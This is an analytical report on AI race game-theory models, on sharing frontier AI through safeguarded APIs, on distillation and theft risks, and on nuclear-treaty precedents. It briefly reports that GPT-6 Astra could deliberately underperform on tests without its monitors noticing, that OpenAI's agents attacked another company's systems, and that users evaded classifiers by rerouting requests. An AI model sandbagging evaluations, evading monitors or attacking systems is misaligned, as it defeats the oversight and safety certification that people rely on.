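Suppose the leader promises the follower access to the AI it builds. This makes losing less painful, so enmity falls to 0.375. The follower would still get 0.5 by overtaking, but it now gets 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 by staying behind, so the law only just holds. The risk falls to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging into joint projects.

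Sharing can also help the follower catch up. If the same access cuts D to 0.2, the follower can win at just under 0.6, so it overtakes again. The risk is then about 40 per cent, the same as with no law and no access.

| Case | Lead D | Enmity e | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.3 | 0.5 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leader must hold 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Follower | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |
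| The same law, with access | 0.3 | 0.375 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| The same law, with access that narrows the lead | 0.2 | 0.375 | Follower | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| No law, with access that narrows the lead | 0.2 | 0.375 | Leader | 0.53 | 47% |
| Both must hold at least 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Leader | About 0.8 | About 20% |

Without a law, the leader's safety level is D/e, the lead divided by enmity, so access makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Here enmity falls by a quarter and the lead by a third, so access without a law makes the race slightly less safe. This is a reason to prefer forms of access that are useful to a hospital but of little use to a rival laboratory.

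A law that binds both teams works much better. If neither may choose a safety level below 0.5, the follower cannot win unless the leader goes above 0.8, so the leader can raise its level to about 0.8. A common minimum of 0.7 would even let the leader choose complete safety without losing.

But even the smallest amount of cheating can undermine the agreement, because in this model the team with the higher score always wins. If the leader relies on the minimum of 0.5 and the follower secretly goes slightly below it, the follower wins and the risk is about 50 per cent, higher than with no agreement.

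### When catching up makes a race safer

A country that learns more about a technology may also learn how to handle it, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that a follower gains speed only by taking less care. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two countries that gain knowledge over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

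Stafford and colleagues found that the effect of closing a gap depends mainly on how much the countries mind losing (their enmity) and whether the follower's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or that technology is poor, the follower waits until it has caught up. Both countries then deploy, so closing the gap raises the risk. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough, it risks deploying while it is still behind. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the follower can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of their examples, the most powerful available version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a version one level below it has a 1 per cent chance.

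A simplified calculation shows why enmity matters. Suppose a follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing changes and it loses later. As before, losing costs it e and a disaster costs it 1. It should gamble if

e × w > (1 − e) × d.

If a follower has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it gambles when its enmity is 0.6, because 0.3 × 0.6 (0.18) is more than 0.2 × 0.4 (0.08). It waits when its enmity is 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.3 (0.09) is less than 0.2 × 0.7 (0.14). An offer of access that reduced enmity this much would prevent the gamble without requiring the follower to promise anything.

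*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simple race and could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one side's recklessness could spread to the other. A government with advisers, elections and an army may behave differently from a person playing a game, but the result suggests that a widening lead can make the follower more dangerous.

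China seems to be a capable follower, since its models are months rather than years behind. If enmity is high, American policies that widen the gap might therefore encourage risky Chinese projects. It is less clear whether catching up would make China more careful. A laboratory that advances through its own research may learn about the dangers, while one that copies an American model's outputs may gain that model's abilities without the same understanding.

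Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help the follower catch up. They would rather reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. Safety research is less reliable, because making a technology safer can increase the overall risk by encouraging countries to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with low enmity, both countries always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, the leader waits until the other catches up, and both then use a weaker version.

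### Luck and secrecy

Research also involves luck, so a slightly better team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the Armstrong model. A team whose score is lower by g wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(m × g)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team that trails by 0.1 wins about 35 per cent of the time if m is 6, and less than 1 per cent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level becomes D/e again.

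When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions improves the chance of winning only slightly, so both sides take more care. The worked example is therefore close to a worst case. A law that slowed only the leader would give the follower less reason to cut precautions if an extra month of progress did not decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the early work on nuclear weapons. Scientists in America, Germany and the Soviet Union published important results on nuclear fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. American scientists began hiding their results once a bomb looked achievable. If AI companies become more certain about how to build much more powerful models, they may become less careful for the same reason.

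Luck also changes how openness affects safety. In the original model, the race is safest when no team knows even its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they learn they are close. Openness is safer than secrecy unless small advantages are very decisive, which in the case the paper plots means m above 6.

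Secrecy made the missile race of the 1950s worse. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America built quickly in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But a close rival's public success can also speed up a race, as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, did for the American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they do not test it.

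In these models, each side chooses once and then the race ends. In a longer race, rivals can watch each other and respond, which makes openness more valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Fudenberg and Koh modelled two companies that could agree to slow down, and found that hidden capabilities make such an agreement harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains why with a similar model, in which a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its AI. A longer delay before deployment lets a company that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

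Holding back finished models to protect America's lead would make it harder to tell whether American laboratories were keeping a promise to slow down. Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could reduce this problem by reporting on models before release.

*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a lead also gives the leader time to respond if the follower cheats on an agreement, because the follower first has to catch up. A follower that depends little on copying catches up sooner, which leaves less time to respond. A narrower lead would therefore require faster inspections, even if it did not make either side less careful.

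### Does shared danger slow anyone down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals may not slow down as the danger grows, even though a disaster would hurt them all. In its model, each side compares moving first with letting the other move first. The shared catastrophe is part of both outcomes, so it cancels out. Each side therefore decides based on the prize, and a worse catastrophe would not make either side wait.

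Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. In their model, companies can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a side expects its restraint to prevent the disaster. Stopping achieves little if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but the danger becomes a reason to agree if the rival will stop too. A country's confidence in the other side's promises therefore matters a lot.

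*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest could lead two countries to choose a moratorium. In its model, racing raises a country's chance of winning but lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. The size of the gain depends on luck. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time when both countries pause, a follower that races alone cuts that to 38 per cent when luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1), but only to 70 per cent when luck plays a large part (σ = 1). In the second case the follower gains little for the extra danger, so a moratorium is much easier to keep. However, the safety level of 0.85 is an assumption and has not been observed.

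### Rewards and penalties

An offer of access is a reward for restraint, while sanctions and export controls are penalties. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties in a race where teams can skip precautions to work faster and tend to imitate whoever is doing well.

In this model, skipping precautions is sometimes better for everyone. Suppose skipping them makes teams 1.5 times as fast but carries a risk p of a disaster that wipes out a team's gains. Teams then do better on average by skipping precautions if (1 − p) × 1.5 is more than 1, so when p is below 33 per cent. Intervention is useful only between 33 and 78 per cent, where all the teams would be better off if everyone took precautions but most end up skipping them. Above 78 per cent, taking precautions becomes common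 without intervention.

Penalties that slow down careless teams work well in that range. Han and colleagues found that they usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards that speed up careful teams. But when the risk is low, strong penalties also suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards do not have this side effect. The researchers therefore think that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is uncertain, and that penalties may work better once people know the risk is high.

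This supports both part of the American complaint about strict controls and the case for access. However, a disaster in this model ruins only the team that took the risk. If it harmed everyone, skipping precautions would benefit society in fewer cases, and the danger of over-regulation would be smaller.

Someone also has to provide the reward. In the model, a careful team that helps other careful teams slows itself down, so it does worse than a careful team that accepts help and gives none. Countries would have the same reason to let others supply the shared AI. Voluntary sharing would probably not last, so a treaty would need to say who provides access and who pays for it.

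Even then, the leader must want to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal that trades knowledge for restraint. Whether the deal works depends on the size of the lead, and in one example the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. A larger lead would prevent cooperation in that example, so narrowing it could make the race safer.

The kind of access also matters. When the leader shares knowledge, the gap stays about the same, so the follower can still threaten to start racing again. If the leader only pays the follower, the gap grows until the leader can stop paying without fearing that threat. The follower can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. *The IAEA Solution* mentions an API as another way to compensate the follower without giving it the underlying knowledge. API access would probably have the same weakness as money. It does little to narrow the lead,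 which makes it the safer kind of access in the Armstrong model but also means the leader may eventually feel free to withdraw it.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of this shows how dangerous the actual race is. Armstrong and colleagues measure the lead in the same units as safety, so using a lead in months in their formula requires an estimate of how many months complete safety would take. Suppose the lead is nine months and enmity is 0.5. If complete safety takes one year, D is 0.75 and the leader can adopt it in full. If it takes two years, D is 0.375 and the leader can adopt a safety level of 0.75, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If it takes five years, the risk is 70 per cent. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two will be enough and Lifland expects the work to take many years, so their disagreement alone is enough to change the result from almost no danger to probable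 disaster.

Enmity is at least as hard to measure. It represents how much worse a safe Chinese AI would be for Washington than a safe American one, on a scale that also includes catastrophe. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies a value close to 1. A hospital director in Brazil might put it close to 0. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is also difficult to quantify, and infer it loosely from how confident people were about a technology at the time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calibrates its model to a period of rapid AI progress, but it uses plausible numbers rather than observations of how companies and governments behave.

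The models also differ on whether the loser's precautions affect the risk. In the worked example, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which both sides' precautions count, because each runs dangerous tests before the race is over. If both contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, teams that don't know their capabilities choose only 55 per cent of the safety level they would otherwise choose. A team's own precautions protect it less when the other team can still cause a disaster. This version seems closer to AI development, where several laboratories run powerful models at once.

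The AI race may not have a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies entering a market later can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and sometimes do better. If AI is such a market, being second is less of a disadvantage, and companies have less reason to cut corners. The paper also considers an endless race in which companies compete to stay ahead. In that race too, a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

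### Whether companies spend their lead on safety

In the Armstrong model, the leader always uses its whole advantage for safety, but real leaders may not. Abiri describes a widespread belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A country that acted on that belief would never use its lead for safety, so a smaller lead would not make its AI development less safe. The claim that a narrower lead is more dangerous thus depends on leaders being willing to slow down when their lead allows it.

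Events in 2026 suggest that leading AI developers are sometimes willing to give up some of their lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos models and, by its own estimate, lost some of its lead as a result. The theoretical model predicts this behavior from a developer that is comfortably ahead.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of that prediction. American companies were months ahead of China, and OpenAI's agents still attacked another company's systems. OpenAI may have cared less about its lead over Chinese laboratories than about how close its American competitors were, or it may not have known that its precautions were inadequate. The race models leave out the second possibility because the teams in them always know how safe they are. More time would help an unaware company only if it used some of that time to look for the problem.

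Anthropic's later restraint is modest compared with the American lead. Its 14-day wait uses up about 5 to 7 per cent of a lead of seven to nine months. The delay to its next model's training is longer, at around two months, and is harder to explain with the Armstrong model, because a laboratory whose closest rivals are only a few months behind should be reluctant to give up that much time. Anthropic may care less about losing than the Armstrong model assumes, or it may have had other reasons for the delay.

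The longer delays before American releases fit the idea that leaders have time to take more care than followers. But a laboratory can spend those months testing a model for dangers or using it to build the next one, and outsiders can't tell which from the delay alone. Evaluators with full access could check how much staff time and compute went into safety work during the delay.

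## Whether access can be given without spreading dangerous capabilities

In the race models, access to the leader's AI makes a follower less desperate to win, but it can also help the follower catch up. A treaty that promises Safe APIs has to provide the first effect while preventing the second. It also has to keep people from using the shared models to build weapons or break into computer systems. AI companies already face both problems with their own customers, and their experience in 2026 shows how well the available controls work.

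### How a shared model would work

Suppose a Brazilian hospital uses an API to reach a model on a foreign provider's computers. The provider has tested the model and found its abilities to be below the agreed ceiling. The hospital tells the provider who its users are. When a doctor sends a question, *classifiers* (programs that look for dangerous requests) check it first. The model answers ordinary questions, but the provider refuses dangerous ones or passes them to a weaker model. The provider also logs requests so it can investigate suspicious users and close their accounts.

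Anthropic already does most of this. When someone sends a risky request to its public model Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran.

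Identifying users takes more than checking who logs in. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into their own software, so employees and contractors may use a model without an account. A Brazilian health ministry given access, for example, would have to vouch for everyone who could use the model through its systems.

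An API is only one way to share AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also considers finished applications, open models and resources such as computing power. These options differ in how much control the supplier keeps.

| What the country receives | What it can do | What the supplier sees | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
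| A finished application, such as a tool that reads X-rays | One kind of task | The requests, if the tool runs on the supplier's computers | The service, if it runs there |
| An API | Any task the safeguards allow | Requests and answers | The service |
| Open weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | Nothing | Nothing, though it can withhold later versions |
| AI chips | Run any model it has, or train a new one | Nothing without inspections or tracking | Nothing, though it can refuse further sales |

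Seeing customers' requests helps the supplier catch misuse, but it also exposes the customers. Anthropic discovered this year that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic saw surveillance data from a user probably linked to China's army, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Those users thought they were using a Chinese model. A country that joined a treaty would accept similar exposure knowingly, and might want an international body to hold the logs instead of an American company.

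### Misuse

Safeguards on a shared model will sometimes fail. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its protections. None found a universal method. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually, and suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every attempt. It therefore tries to make successful attacks narrow or expensive, and to detect them quickly. These measures need logs and the power to close accounts, so they would not work with open weights.

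In one of Anthropic's five biology cases, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safety classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

In another case, a platform served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. Because one careful provider is not enough, a treaty's ceiling would have to cover every provider with a comparable model. Open models would be the hardest to include.

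Two researchers working on venoms and toxins met little resistance from the classifiers because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. These researchers were experts studying new compounds that could become either painkillers or poisons, and a classifier can't identify which one an expert wants. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for users it has vetted.

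Vetting whole institutions is an imprecise way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding every such institution would mainly stop harmless research, but admitting them all would also let in the few dangerous projects.

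A treaty could require governments to vouch for their own laboratories, which would make it harder for criminals and lone researchers to pose as legitimate scientists. It would do much less to stop a government that wanted a weapon, because that government could vouch for the laboratory building it.

### Copying

A company that distils a model, by training its own model on the outputs, gets some of the original's abilities without the provider's controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

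By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of further campaigns. It gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
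| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a shell company to resell access to American models. An earlier letter to two senators gave Alibaba's total as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

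Anthropic made these counts itself and uses them to argue for tighter chip controls. But other American developers describe similar behaviour. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

The Chinese reply is that distillation is normal. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, called it a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is common, but the dispute is about whether it was done with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models.

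American law gives developers only partial protection. The legal research group LawAI thinks these campaigns are very unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets, although using false identities could support a civil or criminal case. A treaty could forbid members to train models on a shared system's answers, but someone would still have to detect violations.

Developers now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially valuable for training other models, and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests copiers harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

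Even a large cut in the number of exchanges might leave a determined copier with enough. A cut of 90 per cent would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 15 million, and a cut of 99 per cent to about 1.5 million. DeepSeek's small model needed only 800,000 examples, though these came from DeepSeek's own model, and many of Alibaba's exchanges are probably useless for training. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected when it tested this in its own research. Hiding the model's reasoning also leaves its actions visible. A customer who asks for a program has to receive it, and can run it to check that it works.

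The defences seem to influence which models people copy. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models. This suggests that limiting who can use a model protects it better than limiting what the public can ask, though far fewer people then benefit.

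Blocking dangerous topics doesn't make copying a model safe. According to Anthropic, a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges it was trained on hardly mention those subjects, because better reasoning improves almost everything a model does. The original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. According to Lawfare, Anthropic claimed in its letter about Alibaba that distillation would help Chinese companies reach the cyber abilities of Anthropic's first Mythos model sooner.

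A treaty would make copying harder to spot, because members would have lawful accounts. If 10,000 Brazilian doctors each sent 80 requests a day, their 800,000 daily requests would equal the number of examples DeepSeek used, so a volume limit alone would not distinguish a health service from someone copying the model. The provider would have to look for repetitive requests concentrated on a few valuable skills. If China joined, its laboratories could openly request what Anthropic says they now obtain through false accounts.

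### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would be worse than distilling it. Distillation produces an imitation and requires many queries, which the provider may notice. A thief with the weights has the model itself and can use it without anyone logging the requests or closing the account.

The way Anthropic releases its strongest models makes theft more dangerous. National Law Review explains that Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. Since the safety classifiers are separate from the model, someone who stole Fable 5's weights would probably get Mythos 5's abilities.

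Sharing a model through an API need not create new copies of its weights for thieves to steal. But a country that fears losing the service might ask for a copy in a data centre on its own territory, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The 2 per cent is an invented figure, and some sites would be much safer than others. A treaty could limit the number of copies by letting several countries share a regional site.

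### Who got the strongest models

Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small number of organisations so they could fix software flaws before attackers found them, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 but kept Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. Anthropic split access to its next version the same way in September, according to its *System Card* (2026). That month OpenAI also limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

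Foreign users' access soon proved fragile. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic. National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Amazon's chief executive had told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

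Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie describes these partners as major American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's also regained access. The government then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

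These events only partly show how America treats foreign governments. Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards, but testing a model doesn't carry a right to use it in hospitals or banks. China, unlike Britain, is a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, and Anthropic also doesn't sell it to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Yet the June order applied to both British and Chinese citizens.

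The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a model within hours. But Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but under a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. A country that relied on a shared model would want at least such a process, and probably a say in the decision.

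### A ceiling for skills that both defend and attack

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) calls for countries to share AI technology while preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. These aims conflict when the same skill is both useful and dangerous. Finding flaws in a bank's software, for example, helps the bank repair them but can also help a thief break in. This overlap was central to the June dispute. American officials saw Fable's ability to find flaws as a security threat, while Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day.

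The strictest ceiling would allow countries to share only models that lack dangerous abilities. Such a model would be safe even if its classifiers failed or someone stole it. But it might also be poor at programming or biology, since the general skills needed for useful work also help with dangerous work. Anthropic instead puts safeguards around a very capable model. This keeps the model more useful, but the ceiling then depends on the safeguards working.

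Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, avoids part of the problem. Repairs to a popular browser protect users everywhere, including in countries without access. But a flaw in software that only Brazilian banks use will probably remain until someone with access looks for it. Brazil would therefore need early access, not just the public version later. Its government might also want to use the model to attack other countries' systems. The provider's logs could reveal some of that activity, but a security agency is unlikely to let a foreign company read its requests.

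Any ceiling also relies on tests of what a model can do, and reliable testing is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this under artificial conditions, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary use. But it weakens Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, so someone certifying a model for a hundred countries would need better evidence than a low score.

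### Whether the safe version is worth having

Fable 5 suggests that a restricted model can still be very useful. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never needed the weaker model. In those sessions, Anthropic says, Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. The figure is the company's own, but it is what one would expect, since most of the public's requests have nothing to do with viruses or hacking.

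The safeguards may affect some users much more than others. If a hospital had 10,000 sessions a day, fewer than 500 would be affected at the average rate, but its virologists might encounter the safeguards every day and its receptionists never. Safeguards can also lower test results. In a test described in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable passed 22 per cent of tasks overall, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5, and 17.6 per cent of those that the safeguards diverted to the older model. The article adds that Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time, so a country could test a shared model before joining a treaty and later receive a noticeably different service.

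Users can at least see when Fable's safeguards pass a request to the older model. Anthropic had originally planned to weaken some answers about frontier AI development without telling the user. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry reaction. A country that had agreed not to build frontier models would have little reason to object to weaker answers on that subject. But if a provider could weaken answers secretly, the country could never be sure that its doctors were getting the model's best advice. A treaty should therefore require providers to disclose every restriction and tell users when one applies.

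Even with these limits, a model as good as Fable would be far better than anything a country like Brazil could soon build itself. It would probably satisfy the health ministry, but not a defence ministry that wanted the abilities these limits exclude.

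## Whether offers of access bring states into agreements and keep them there

A health ministry that accepted limits in exchange for a model like Fable would depend on its supplier for years, and the supplier's government might change its mind. Governments have made similar bargains before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 soon added payments to help poorer countries stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country belongs to both, which is encouraging, but there are too few non-members for comparison to show easily why countries joined.

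### What the nuclear treaty promised

Countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons accepted *safeguards*, inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to account for their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article names no quantity, price or supplier, so a country that cannot get a reactor would struggle to show that anyone has broken the treaty.

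The IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme delivers some of what Article IV promises. It provides training, expert advice and equipment for medicine, agriculture, energy and water, and about 80 per cent of the agency's members receive something every year, according to Getmansky, a political scientist at the University of Essex. But a country can belong to the IAEA without joining the NPT. Pakistan has received this help and never signed the treaty, so the programme can't have given countries much reason to sign.

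Reactors are more valuable, and countries mostly get them through deals with individual suppliers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 such agreements from 1950 to 2000 to learn why governments offer this help. He found strong evidence that they do it for strategic reasons and very little that they do it to prevent the spread of weapons. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, for example, he explains that the United States helped Iran from 1957 to 1979 to strengthen their alliance and influence Iran's policy on oil prices.

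The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a poor test of whether a dependable reward would attract members, because nuclear suppliers never consistently offered one. Suppliers do not reward restraint when they help friendly states regardless of what those states promise about weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters even exempted India from their rules, although India had tested bombs and stayed outside the treaty.

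### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

The best-known statistical studies are about a side effect of the bargain. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same collection of agreements and found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and also more likely to acquire them, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

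Iran shows how this can happen. America supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran, the enriched uranium to fuel it, and shielded rooms called hot cells, where technicians can separate plutonium. Between 1988 and 1992, long after the alliance had ended, Iran secretly practised separating plutonium from material it had irradiated in that reactor.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, noted that earlier studies had omitted the most widely available source of help, the IAEA's programme. They found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they had received IAEA help with the *fuel cycle*, which means making reactor fuel and handling it after use. The programme also covers medicine and farming, so the finding suggests that a supplier can reduce the danger by choosing what to share.

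Reverse causation could explain part of the association. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor first, and it would then appear in the data as a country that received help and later sought weapons.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines nuclear power rather than agreements. Miller counted 28 countries that had built, started building or inherited a power reactor and did not seek nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that sought them from 1954 onwards, only five had an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. On these counts, 33 countries had an energy programme before any attempt to get nuclear weapons, and five of them (15 per cent) later sought them.

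That percentage is weak evidence about cause because it leaves out countries without reactors. Miller therefore compared the two groups statistically. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start seeking weapons or, among those that did, to succeed. With only 17 cases, the analysis could have missed a fairly large effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts research reactors and training, while Miller counts only power programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, a clear case for Fuhrmann's argument that Miller's measure excludes. Small, flexible equipment that scientists can use to learn how the technology works may be more dangerous to share than a large power station.

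Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' ability to build weapons. Few other researchers in this debate seem to think it has this effect.

### How dependence restrained the buyers

Miller agrees that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects offset this. The programme attracts attention, because the country has to buy from foreign companies, and its reactors give inspectors and intelligence agencies something to watch. The programme also gives the country more to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on exports.

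The suppliers used this leverage. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those America had not supplied, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. In the 1970s American pressure also stopped or limited exports of equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or led to tighter safeguards on them.

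For AI, this is the most encouraging part of the nuclear record. Reactor fuel resembles a model behind an API, because the buyer must keep returning to the supplier. A state with its own enrichment plant no longer needs the supplier, and the same is true of one with the chips and knowledge to train a model. Fuhrmann's remedy is to require customers to go without enrichment and reprocessing plants, much as a treaty might share the use of a model but not the means to build one.

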